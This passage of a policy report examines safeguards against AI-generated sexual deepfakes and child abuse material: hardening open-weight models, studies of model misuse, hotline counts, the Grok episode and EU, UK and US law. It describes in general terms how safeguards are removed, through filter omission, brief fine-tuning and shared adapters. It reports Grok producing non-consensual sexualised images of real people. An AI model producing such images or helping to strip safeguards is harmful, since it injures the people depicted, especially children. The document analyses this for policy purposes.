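Henderson and colleagues noted that restricting access to a model fails if one equally capable model is openly available. The same is true of hardening. The original versions of the Stable Diffusion models in these experiments have been public for years, so hardening a new model can only deny the adversary whatever that model does better than the old ones, such as producing more realistic pictures or longer clips.

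That may still be useful if a new open video model is well ahead of every unprotected alternative, because its developer would then control an ability that adversaries can't get elsewhere. The advantage would last until another developer released a comparable model without the protection.

### Does added cost deter anyone?

Defenders of the approach reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. Most people who misuse a generator presumably aren't machine-learning engineers, and many may give up if retraining takes thousands of pictures, hours of computing and some skill. Henderson and colleagues make a similar argument and propose hardening as one safeguard among several.

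The evidence for this is indirect. The experiments show that hardening can increase the effort an attack requires, by a factor of 25 in the case of Patronus. They don't show how people respond to that increase, because none of them involved people who wanted to misuse a model.

Deterrence may also be weaker than the numbers indicate, because only one person has to remove the protection. Kang and colleagues note that an adversary who has done so once can reuse the altered model on any number of images. That person can also share the model, and everyone else then only has to download a file. Similarly, Henderson and colleagues report that users were soon posting tutorials on how to remove Stable Diffusion's original safety filter.

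How well hardening deters casual users probably depends less on how long the first attack takes than on how easily they can find the altered model. If sharing sites detect and remove altered versions, casual users have to do nearly all the work of the attack themselves. Otherwise, hardening mostly delays the release of the first unprotected copy.

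## What has happened after image and video models were released?

The evidence on whether safeguards change how people behave with models already in use comes from search results, download counts, hotline reports and the public failure of one hosted service. Nobody has released the same model with and without safeguards to compare how much people misuse each version.

### Ten open video models

Kamachee and colleagues made the most direct attempt to link safeguards with misuse. They took the ten open-weight video model families with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on the hosting site Hugging Face in October 2025, and checked what each developer had reported about preventing sexual deepfakes.

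| Safeguard | Developers who reported it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content out of the training data | 2 |
| Suppressing it after training, or resisting retraining | 0 |
| Testing whether the model could produce it | 2 |
| Repeating such tests after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Licence terms against non-consensual sexual images | 5 |

Even the safeguards that developers report are hard to judge. The developers of CogVideoX told the researchers by email that they had filtered and tested, but didn't explain how. Another developer devoted one sentence of a technical report to filtering. The developers of Cosmos gave the fullest account of testing, which included attempts to make the model produce sexual content and CSAM.

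The researchers then counted how often each family appeared in searches for sexual and for other material on Civitai, in an archive of its content and on six Reddit forums. Two families made up about 86 percent of the sexual results on Reddit, compared with 40 percent of the other results. Kamachee and colleagues say that four of the ten families were used disproportionately for sexual content, though only one of the four had a larger share of sexual results than of other results on every measure. That family accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai but also 91 percent of the others, so its dominance mostly reflects its general popularity.

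Reported safeguards didn't predict misuse in this sample. The model family whose share of sexual listings exceeded its share of ordinary listings everywhere came from one of the two developers who reported filtering. Another developer reported no safeguards, yet its family made up 13.6 percent of the ordinary model listings on Civitai and the archive and only 0.7 percent of the sexual ones. Two of the four overrepresented families had licences that prohibited non-consensual sexual images.

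This doesn't show that safeguards are useless. A developer may filter well and never mention it, or report a filter that hardly works. People also choose models for their quality and ease of use. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers for details and got one brief reply. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't directly connect safeguards with harm. They also had to use all sexual content as a proxy for non-consensual content, although much sexual content may be lawful. Their conclusion that developers who release such models without effective safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm therefore depends more on laboratory studies and the history of image models than on this comparison.

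### The filtered model that people abandoned

The successive generations of Stable Diffusion come closer to a natural experiment. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which it had not done effectively for the previous generation. Kamachee and colleagues think that, after users complained, the company stopped filtering for the next generation, though its technical report gives no details. They counted the models people had shared on Civitai for each generation. The last column is calculated from their ratios of sexual to other models.

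| Generation | Results for sexual content | Fine-tuned models tagged as sexual | Other fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | About 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, filtered | 128 | 186 | About 930 |
| After | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | About 27,600 |

The number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200 from the first generation to the second. The number of other models also fell, by a factor of about 80, so most of the decline came from people adapting Stable Diffusion 2 less overall. Some people avoided it because of the filter. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the model "because it can not generate any NSFW content", while another complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design and users' preferences may also have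 contributed to the decline.

In laboratory tests, Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce explicit pictures, and fine-tuning can restore what a filter removes. Few people seem to have done either, presumably because they could keep using the older model. The filter probably reduced sexual use of Stable Diffusion 2, but these counts can't establish that it reduced sexual use overall, since users could switch to the older model.

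Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles still matter when many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. In South Korea, teenagers made up more than 80 percent of those eventually arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024, according to police figures reported in *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and removes CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues cite research on digital piracy, in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though anyone determined could still find it. The piracy research is better evidence for making abusive tools hard to find than for changing the models themselves, so much of the responsibility falls on the sites that host those tools.

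### Adapters that depict real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the models on Civitai that their creators had tagged as depicting a celebrity. By December 2024 there were 34,439, about 80 percent of them tagged as LoRA adapters. People had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since November 2022, and creators had uploaded almost 2,400 of them in the last month of that period. Creators applied the celebrity tag loosely, since at least one "celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

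Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded all these models, an average of more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. Most people who used the models therefore did not have to train one themselves, so a safeguard that makes training harder would have affected them only if it had also stopped the uploaders.

The count doesn't show how many of the models were used to make sexual images. Creators had tagged 14.5 percent as "sexy" and well under 1 percent with anything more explicit, but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, 96 percent of them women, and none of the descriptions mentioned consent.

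Both hosts already had rules that should have limited this. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, yet the researchers found almost 200 such models there. Civitai's rules covered suggestive pictures of real people, but not models that could make them if the sample pictures on the model's page were innocent.

Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to depict children photorealistically and took this as a sign that active enforcement can work. However, they searched names and descriptions, which uploaders can disguise.

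In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to recreate real people's likenesses. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the ban followed new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Users responded by archiving more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploading them to another large host. That host's policy prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

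The ban probably still made many of the models harder to find, since the 5,000 rescued ones are about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier. But it couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched the two hosts for terms often associated with abusive models and found more than 29,000 models. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 34,439 to establish a trend, because many of the terms also have innocent uses and the search didn't specifically count models of real people.

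Models specialised for CSAM circulate mostly out of sight of these hosts. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such models on a single forum, some of them trained to reproduce the likenesses of known victims. Child safety expert Rebecca Portnoff said offenders use more than 500 open models for CSAM, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier (Tangermann 2026, *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation).

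### What a hotline can measure

The IWF publishes the most detailed regular counts of AI-generated CSAM. The table covers only material realistic enough for British law to treat it like a photograph.

| Period | Reports containing such material | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,050 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | Not given | 6,310 | Not given |

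The 2025 figures come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and its companion pages on images and videos. The 2024 figures come from an earlier IWF page, *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, and the number of still images is the total minus the videos. The half-year figure, which covers only still images, comes from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The 40 percent in that headline is based on a slightly lower count for 2025. The half-year figure is 38 percent higher than the full-year 2025 figure of 4,586.

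The combined total rose by only 14 percent in 2025, because still images fell by about a third while videos went from almost none to thousands. The IWF says that the spread of open video models that year "may also have contributed", and its analysts saw those models become popular with offenders immediately. AI-generated material still made up only 1 percent of the criminal images the hotline dealt with and about 5 percent of the criminal videos.

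A hotline can establish what offenders are able to make, because one confirmed example is enough to show that someone can make it. In early 2024, IWF analysts described the first fully synthetic video they found as closer to a choppy series of photographs than a proper video. By the end of 2025, they were seeing long scenes with several characters and generated voices.

The number of examples is much harder to interpret. It depends on where analysts search and what the public reports, and a single report can contain hundreds of images. One creator can also make a large set showing the same child, so the count doesn't measure the number of offenders or victims. Better models can lower the figure. In 2024, analysts recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested it was, so the most convincing images could have passed as photographs. Analysts also can't see what people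 keep on their own devices or share through encrypted networks.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports from technology companies, received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. That is more than a 22-fold increase in a year when the IWF's total grew by 14 percent. Tangermann describes these as reports of AI-generated CSAM, but Kamachee and colleagues note that the 2024 figure also included things like grooming guides and apps for faking nude pictures. Neither series is a simple measure of how much abuse material exists, because the totals depend heavily on the method of counting.

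Reports from children are closer to a count of victims. A British service that helps children remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and the rise may be partly because more people know about the service.

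None of these figures show which model made an image, and this is the biggest gap for judging safeguards. Files sometimes contain that information, but offenders can remove it. Without it, nobody can tell whether a better-protected model produced less abuse material than a poorly protected one, or whether the total would have grown faster without any safeguards.

IWF analysts have seen offenders advise one another against using hosted models for fear of being traced, and some forums ban people who try to use one. Open-weight models remain their "tool of choice". Monitoring by hosts seems to deter these offenders from using hosted models, but not from making CSAM.

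### Grok

The fear of being traced evidently didn't deter people from using Grok, the hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures in public. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues had found little sign of trouble. Grok's video generator made up 12.7 percent of the sexual discussions in their Reddit sample, but a larger share of the other discussions. Then, in late December, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in one hour, from a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh on 8 January 2026.

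Not all sexualised images are prohibited, and many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear. But Reuters found that users had generated images of women and children in minimal clothing, often without consent, according to Arab News' *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026).

The company changed its response twice in less than two weeks:

1. On 3 January, X blamed the users. It said it would remove illegal content and suspend accounts, but announced no change to Grok, as Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).
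2. By 9 January, Grok was telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still did it for free. TechSpot found that even on X, the limit stopped only free users' public requests to the chatbot, and other routes to the same editing feature stayed open.
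3. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too. It also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, DW reported.

The second step drew particular criticism, with lawmakers and victims calling it "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Outside pressure continued after the announcements. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes, according to a letter described in an NBC News report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

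The reports on the January measures describe the restrictions X announced for Grok but don't repeat Oh's hourly count afterwards. In October, Tangermann wrote that CSAM made with the company's models had continued to "run rampant", but gave no rate to compare with January's. The evidence supports saying that xAI closed some routes and that the first restriction left obvious ones open, but it isn't enough to estimate how much the abuse fell.

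Hosting a model doesn't have to lead to widespread misuse. For DALL-E 2, a hosted image model from 2022, OpenAI filtered the training data, checked prompts and images, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers got the model to produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to target individuals. Misuse of a private service is harder for outsiders to see than misuse on a social network, so this is weaker evidence than a measured rate of misuse would be. DALL-E 2 was also less capable than today's models.

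### Doe v. xAI

A lawsuit filed against xAI in late August 2026 makes more serious claims about Grok. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, is a woman whose abuser filmed her as a small child and distributed the recordings. Jankowicz (2026) summarises her complaint in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*. Jankowicz, who campaigns against deepfake abuse and has been a victim of it, openly takes Doe's side.

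Doe alleges that material showing her abuse entered Grok, and that Grok has produced new images of her. Her lawyers say that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which works to remove CSAM, has identified AI-generated CSAM of her on xAI's service. They also argue that xAI's terms let the company train on public posts and Grok's own images by default, so abusive images could become training data for the model. Jankowicz reports no court finding on any of these allegations.

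Proof that Grok generated sexual images of Doe wouldn't by itself prove that xAI had trained it on recordings of her abuse. A user could have supplied a photograph of her, and a model can combine a face with sexual content it learned from other material. To prove the claim about training, her lawyers would probably need xAI's records or a way to trace the recordings' influence on the model.

Blocking requests and checking pictures could stop the output, but if the training data includes material showing Doe's abuse, xAI would also need to retrain the model or use unlearning to remove that material's influence on the weights.

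### What a developer can still correct

In its flawed response, xAI used powers that the publisher of an open-weight model gives up. It could change what Grok did for every user of X at once, without anyone installing an update. It could apply different rules in different countries, restrict a feature to paying customers and suspend accounts. When the first restriction proved to have gaps, it could add another within days. Musk also invited users to try to break the new moderation, which makes sense only if the company can fix the flaws they find.

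A publisher can release a safer successor, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 2, but can't make people switch to it. It can also withdraw the official download or ask hosting sites to remove abusive adapters. None of this changes a copy that somebody already has, or stops that person from sharing it.

Mistakes in training data are just as hard to undo. The organisation LAION released a large collection of links to web images in March 2022. Researchers found links to CSAM in it in December 2023. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this helped only developers who trained new models afterwards. Developers had already trained several generators on the original, including early Stable Diffusion models that people still use.

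A developer who intends to publish a model's weights can first offer the model as a hosted service, see how people misuse it, and retrain it before the weights become public. None of the ten video developers reported using this kind of staged release. Kamachee and colleagues recommend it but acknowledge that it is a heavier burden for small developers and academics than for large companies. It would also miss offenders who avoid hosted services, and it would reveal little about what people could do with the weights unless the developer offered fine-tuning during the hosted stage.

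## Do present laws target what a model can do or how it is used?

Most laws on prohibited content depend on what a person has done, such as making, keeping or sharing an illegal image, or building a tool to make more. The model's capability makes little difference. The main exception is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. Its bans on certain generators, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, depend partly on what a system can foreseeably produce.

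| What triggers the law | Examples | Could it catch the publisher of a general-purpose open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of a tool | EU AI Act, British offences on generators, a Texas law | Not unless the publisher built or adapted the model for that purpose |
| Foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | EU AI Act | Possibly |
| Possessing a tool | British offence on CSAM generators | Not unless someone has adapted the model for CSAM |
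| Making or possessing an image | Criminal law in many countries | No, it applies to the user |
| Sharing an image | US Take It Down Act | No, it applies to the person who shares it and to platforms |

### The two European bans

One ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, including wholly synthetic material. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Under either ban, a provider may not release a system in the EU if:

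1. producing the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose; or
2. such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The rule on intended purpose covers "nudification" apps, which people use to make someone in a photograph appear naked. The rule on foreseeable output comes closer to regulating ability, since authorities have to consider the system's design, training, architecture and capabilities. But a system doesn't break this rule just by being able to produce prohibited images. According to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. A company may therefore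 host a model that can generate images of naked adults, as long as its safeguards reliably stop users from making such images of real people without their consent.

The recital also lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Some of these change the model and others apply outside it, and the recital doesn't rank them. The list omits concept erasure, unlearning and tamper resistance, but it is open-ended, so a provider could presumably rely on them too.

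To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art *and* demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The developer of an open-weight model may meet the first requirement but not the second. It could use the best published method of erasing nudity and still release a model that users can retrain in an afternoon to generate nudity again. The safeguards would then be inadequate, unless authorities decide that the developer does not have to prevent retraining.

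The regulation sets no number for "sufficiently reduce". In the security game, a rate of one prohibited picture in 10,000 attempts delays an adversary by less than a day, though it may sound like a sufficient reduction. A provider could also argue that such a rare result isn't "reproducible". That argument has some force for a hosted service that closes suspicious accounts, but much less for a model that people can run overnight at home.

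### What counts as an intimate image

The ban on intimate images applies only if the *person* is depicted realistically. A believable naked body counts even if the setting is impossible or the body doesn't match the real person's, but a cartoonish one doesn't. Realistic pictures of partly undressed people fall outside the ban if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. The ban would therefore probably allow a service that made only pictures of adults in bikinis or underwear, a kind of picture Grok often made.

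Editing an existing intimate picture is also outside the ban if the edit doesn't expose more of the body or change the nature of the sexual activity. The recital's examples are changing the background and increasing the contrast.

Because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, the regulation covers how a system is distributed. A provider that intends its system to make intimate images of identifiable people should distribute it in a way that allows their consent to be reliably collected and proved. A hosted service could ask for proof before generating anything. The publisher of an open-weight model probably couldn't do the same, since people running the model privately could skip the check.

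### Does the ban reach open weights?

The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited systems. Publishing weights may still fall outside the bans, because the bans apply to AI *systems*, and a file of weights is only one part of a system. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish online-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) thinks that someone who modifies a general model and provides a finished system for making prohibited material may be covered. He finds it less obvious that distributing the weights themselves is covered.

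The recital gives some reason to think that legislators meant to include open releases. Under it, when people get round a safeguard, the provider's corrective measures should be reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". That wording would be odd if open releases were never covered. Developers also often publish weights with the code needed to run them, and sometimes with filters, which makes the package look much more like a system.

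Even then, a lot depends on what "significant technical modification" means, and the regulation doesn't define it. The experiments and incidents described earlier suggest why the definition matters.

| What someone does to get prohibited content | Effort | Is it a significant technical modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the prompt | Almost none | No |
| Leaves out a separate filter | Trivial for early Stable Diffusion | Probably not |
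| Adds an adapter that someone else trained | A download | Unclear |
| Fine-tunes the model | As little as 16 minutes on one graphics processor | Unclear |
| Trains a comparable model from scratch | Thousands of processor-hours or more | Yes |

The last column is an interpretation, since the bans are days old and no court has ruled on them. If "significant" refers to effort, fine-tuning for 16 minutes hardly qualifies, and a developer would have to make its model resist retraining, which nobody has shown how to do reliably. If it refers to the kind of change, fine-tuning probably qualifies, because it alters the model's weights. The developer would then mainly have to stop people from producing prohibited content with the model as released, and data filtering combined with erasure might be enough.

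Adapters are the hardest case. Training one is some kind of technical modification, but most users only download a finished file. They could be said to modify the model each time they load the file, or only to benefit from a modification someone else has already made. The rule on intended purpose seems more likely to cover someone who publishes an adapter specifically for undressing people. But the AI Act defines placing something on the market in terms of commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads the file for free may fall outside that rule too.

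The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, its press release from the day the bans took effect. The new guidelines will complement its existing ones on the AI Act's prohibitions, which the Commission describes as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A developer who follows the new guidelines could therefore still lose in court.

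The duty to correct misuse is easier to interpret, and it falls more heavily on hosts. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, may have to track misuse and act on reports. The publisher of an open-weight model only has to do what is reasonable for that kind of release, which can hardly include recalling copies from people's computers.

### Private use

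The ban on *using* these systems covers only a "deployer" who uses one for the purpose of making prohibited material. It doesn't cover accidental results, and people may still use a poorly safeguarded system for lawful purposes.

The AI Act also excludes from the definition of a deployer anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity, and the new regulation did not change that definition. A man who downloads a model and uses it for his own purposes to undress a colleague in a photograph therefore seems to fall outside the ban, though he may still be breaking national criminal law. Alexandersson writes that the ban does cover private individuals, but the definition makes that reading difficult.

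The EU's criminal rules don't fully close this gap. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise creating a sexual deepfake and then making it accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to punish someone who keeps the deepfake private, though they can choose to.

The EU is revising its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. INHOPE reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement in June 2026. The revised rules address AI-generated CSAM, deepfakes, and AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. They wouldn't replace the AI Act's rule on foreseeable output, since a general-purpose model that can produce CSAM isn't specifically designed for it. As of 2 December, the agreement still needed formal adoption,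 after which member states would have to write it into national law.

### Enforcement in Europe

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the AI Act's bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Such fines could worry a large developer but have little effect on an anonymous uploader. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, the week before, 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

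The European Commission is also using the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On the first day of the bans, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services. These questions concern access to tools, so the Commission doesn't need to establish what any model can do.

Small websites are harder to reach. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. But they found live manipulated pictures of only eight members. For 22, they found "gateway" pages, which showed the politician's biography or portrait alongside links to AI generation tools.

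A gateway page can help someone make an intimate image by linking to a generator, without hosting the generator or the image. Linking to an AI system doesn't clearly count as placing it on the market, so the AI Act's bans may not apply to the page's owner. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to cover such pages, along with the misuse of open-weight models.

### British offences on tools

The United Kingdom has gone further by making it a crime to possess certain tools. The government's bill, which became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a CSAM generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The bill's definition of a generator covered programs and electronic files, but only if they were made or adapted for creating CSAM or helping to create it.

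This wording covers the specialised models that IWF analysts found on offenders' forums, and it should also cover adapters. It doesn't cover an ordinary open-weight model, even one that would produce CSAM if prompted, because nobody made it for that purpose. A prosecutor needs to show what the tool is for, and the evidence may include its training data, its name or the forum where the suspect got it.

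Separate parts, like those in Mai and colleagues' example of a seized device, are harder to prosecute. If each part has ordinary uses, the prosecutor may have to argue that the suspect adapted them into a generator by combining them. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model to test it could commit the same offence, which is one reason authorised testers need a legal defence.

Newer offences cover tools for making intimate images of adults. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police from October 2026, concerns tools that create or share fake intimate images. As its title indicates, the guidance is about making and supplying these tools, so the law seems to treat merely possessing one differently from possessing a CSAM generator. Using one to make a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is a separate offence.

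### The American ruling on private possession

American law focuses first on the image and whether a real child was involved. In 2024, federal agents arrested Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. Prosecutors accused him of using Stable Diffusion to make sexually explicit images of minors. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending some to a minor. A federal judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025, and the Justice Department appealed.

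In late August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. As Jankowicz describes the ruling, the First Amendment protects the private possession of AI-generated CSAM if it depicts no real person and stays in the home. The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remain.

The ruling rests on two Supreme Court cases. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. It later allowed states to ban possession of CSAM even at home, because of the harm to the children shown. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down parts of a ban on "virtual" material, reasoning that such images record no crime and making them creates no victims. Together, the cases mean that the 1969 rule still protects possession of an obscene picture of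 an invented child, but only at home.

The appeals judges wrote that they had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but were not free to redraw them. According to Loupia (2026), in *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles*, the judges want the Supreme Court to reconsider the question.

The ruling's protection is narrow. It wouldn't cover a picture made with an adapter trained on a real child's photographs, because that picture would depict a real child. It probably wouldn't cover a picture made with a hosted model either, because the picture would have been on the provider's servers before it reached the home. The ruling most helps someone who runs an open-weight model privately, asks for an invented child and shows nobody the result. In three states, the federal government now can't prosecute that person for having the pictures, though it may still be able to prosecute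 them for making the pictures.

Jankowicz objects that AI-generated CSAM always has real victims because the models' training datasets contain images of abuse. Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 suspected instances of CSAM in a training dataset for Stable Diffusion, the model Anderegg used. If a court accepted that this made real children part of the production, the reasoning of the 2002 case would no longer apply.

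The objection is strong for models trained on CSAM, but it doesn't apply to every model. A generator trained only on lawful pictures may still be able to produce CSAM by combining concepts it learned separately. A developer who removed all CSAM from its training data would do what the law and child protection organisations want, but would also weaken the argument that the model's output has real victims. To ban possession of those pictures, a legislature would need a different justification, such as the difficulty of telling them apart from photographs of real abuse.

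European law has a similar exception. The 2011 directive lets member states exempt realistic images of an invented child that someone makes and keeps purely for private use. There must be no risk that the images will spread, and the person must not have used real abuse material to produce them. This last condition raises much the same question as Jankowicz does about whether training a model on abuse material counts as using it to produce every later picture.

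### American laws on sharing and on tools

The main federal law on sexual images of adults is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It doesn't criminalize generating an image that nobody shares, or building the generator.

The Act also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. The United Kingdom has introduced the same limit, while Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU has no fixed deadline. A removal rule applies equally whether the image came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or ordinary editing software, but it takes effect only after the image is online and someone has found it.

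Some states have laws aimed at tools. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This is much narrower than the EU's rule on foreseeable output. A developer that knows people will misuse its model can still comply if it also intends the model for other uses, and even the maker of a nudification app might cite an innocent use.

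California has focused on the businesses around the tools. Since a 2025 change to its law, people depicted in sexual deepfakes can sue those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly help with the abuse, which can include companies that supply services to deepfake pornography sites. Plaintiffs have to show what a company knew and did, but not what the underlying model can produce.

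## Should rules target capability or use?

Lawmakers who want less prohibited content have to decide whether to regulate the model's developer, the maker of an abusive app, the user, or the companies that host tools and handle payments for them. A rule about capability works only if developers can remove an ability and regulators can check that they did, while a rule about use depends on someone being able to find the user.

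### Requiring inability

The argument for requiring models to be incapable of producing prohibited content is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. People run their copies privately, so nobody can reliably step in after release. Acting once an image is online is also too late for the person in it. In the European Commission's announcement of the EU's new bans, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". She was defending a rule that accepts adequate safeguards, but her reasoning also supports a stricter rule.

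Creţu and colleagues come closest to proposing the strict standard of incapability, but they propose it as a goal for defences and don't ask legislators to enact it. Thorn's recommendation to keep pictures of children out of datasets with adult sexual content is narrower, because a developer can follow it and still publish a model that other people can retrain.

No open model that depicts people is known to meet the strict standard. A developer could leave people out of the training data, but few would want the resulting model as a general image generator, and fine-tuning might still teach it to depict them.

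A regulator also couldn't certify that a model complies, because failed attacks only rule out the attacks that someone tried. Supporters reasonably reply that a regulator doesn't need to certify anything. It could publish the standard, wait for someone to break a model easily, and then act. Many product safety rules work this way. But every general open-weight image model would probably fail currently, so the rule would effectively ban publishing them.

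Someone could openly defend that ban by arguing that the public would lose private copies and the freedom to modify them, but could still generate images with hosted models. Civil-society groups object to the effect on competition and research. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports a warning from the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse could cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Grok's failure also shows that moving everyone to hosted models helps only if the hosts block prohibited content.

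An inability rule would also block lawful uses. The European Union's regulation lists several that its bans don't cover, including apps for trying on clothes, anatomical simulations for medicine, artistic nudes, and intimate pictures of adults who have given explicit consent. A model can't distinguish consensual pictures from non-consensual ones, so a developer who had to remove the ability to make non-consensual pictures would have to remove the ability to make consensual ones too. Lawmakers could exempt specialised medical models and restrict access to them, but that wouldn't help an artist who works with nudes. Removing the ability to depict children instead of nudity would leave that artist unaffected, but it would harm anyone illustrating a school textbook.

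Finally, the rule wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded. At most, it could keep people from getting the improvements in newer models until a developer not subject to the rule published an equally good one. Those improvements matter more for video than for still images.

### Requiring reasonable safeguards

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, set out AlgorithmWatch's alternative while the EU was still negotiating its bans. They support a ban on tools for sexual deepfakes, but argue that it is virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody will get round a safeguard. Making providers liable every time somebody did would treat careful providers like careless ones, so they propose penalising only providers that fail to put adequate safeguards in place or to correct misuse. They would make a third party that strips the safeguards from a model and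 builds something abusive with it liable for the new system.

In return, they would require developers to build protection into both the underlying model and the prompting interface, keep testing it, and give users a way to report weaknesses. Apps that edit pictures of real people would have to obtain those people's consent, except for art and satire.

The EU adopted much of this approach. Its legislators argue that the bans are a proportionate limit on free expression and business, partly because providers of general systems only need to take "reasonable and adequate" measures. Köver adds that, for a general system, the ban applies to the part that generates the prohibited content, so a company wouldn't have to withdraw a whole chatbot because its image editor was unsafe.

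This standard is demanding, but a provider can meet it for a hosted model. It suits open-weight models less well. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann say the law shouldn't ban systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with "considerable effort". Leaving out a separate filter takes almost no effort, and 16 minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor doesn't take much either. Many of the open models they want to protect would therefore not meet that criterion.

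They could answer that the effort of training a model includes learning how, collecting pictures and being willing to try, and that many people who would type a prompt would never do it. That seems right, but we can't tell from the history of Stable Diffusion 2 how many would give up, because its users could go back to an earlier, unfiltered version.

Holding whoever removes the safeguards liable has a similar limit. It works against an identifiable company, but when someone uploads an altered model anonymously, the original developer is excused and nobody else can be held liable. This approach may still be more practical than it sounds, because far fewer people upload models than use them, at least for the celebrity models on Civitai.

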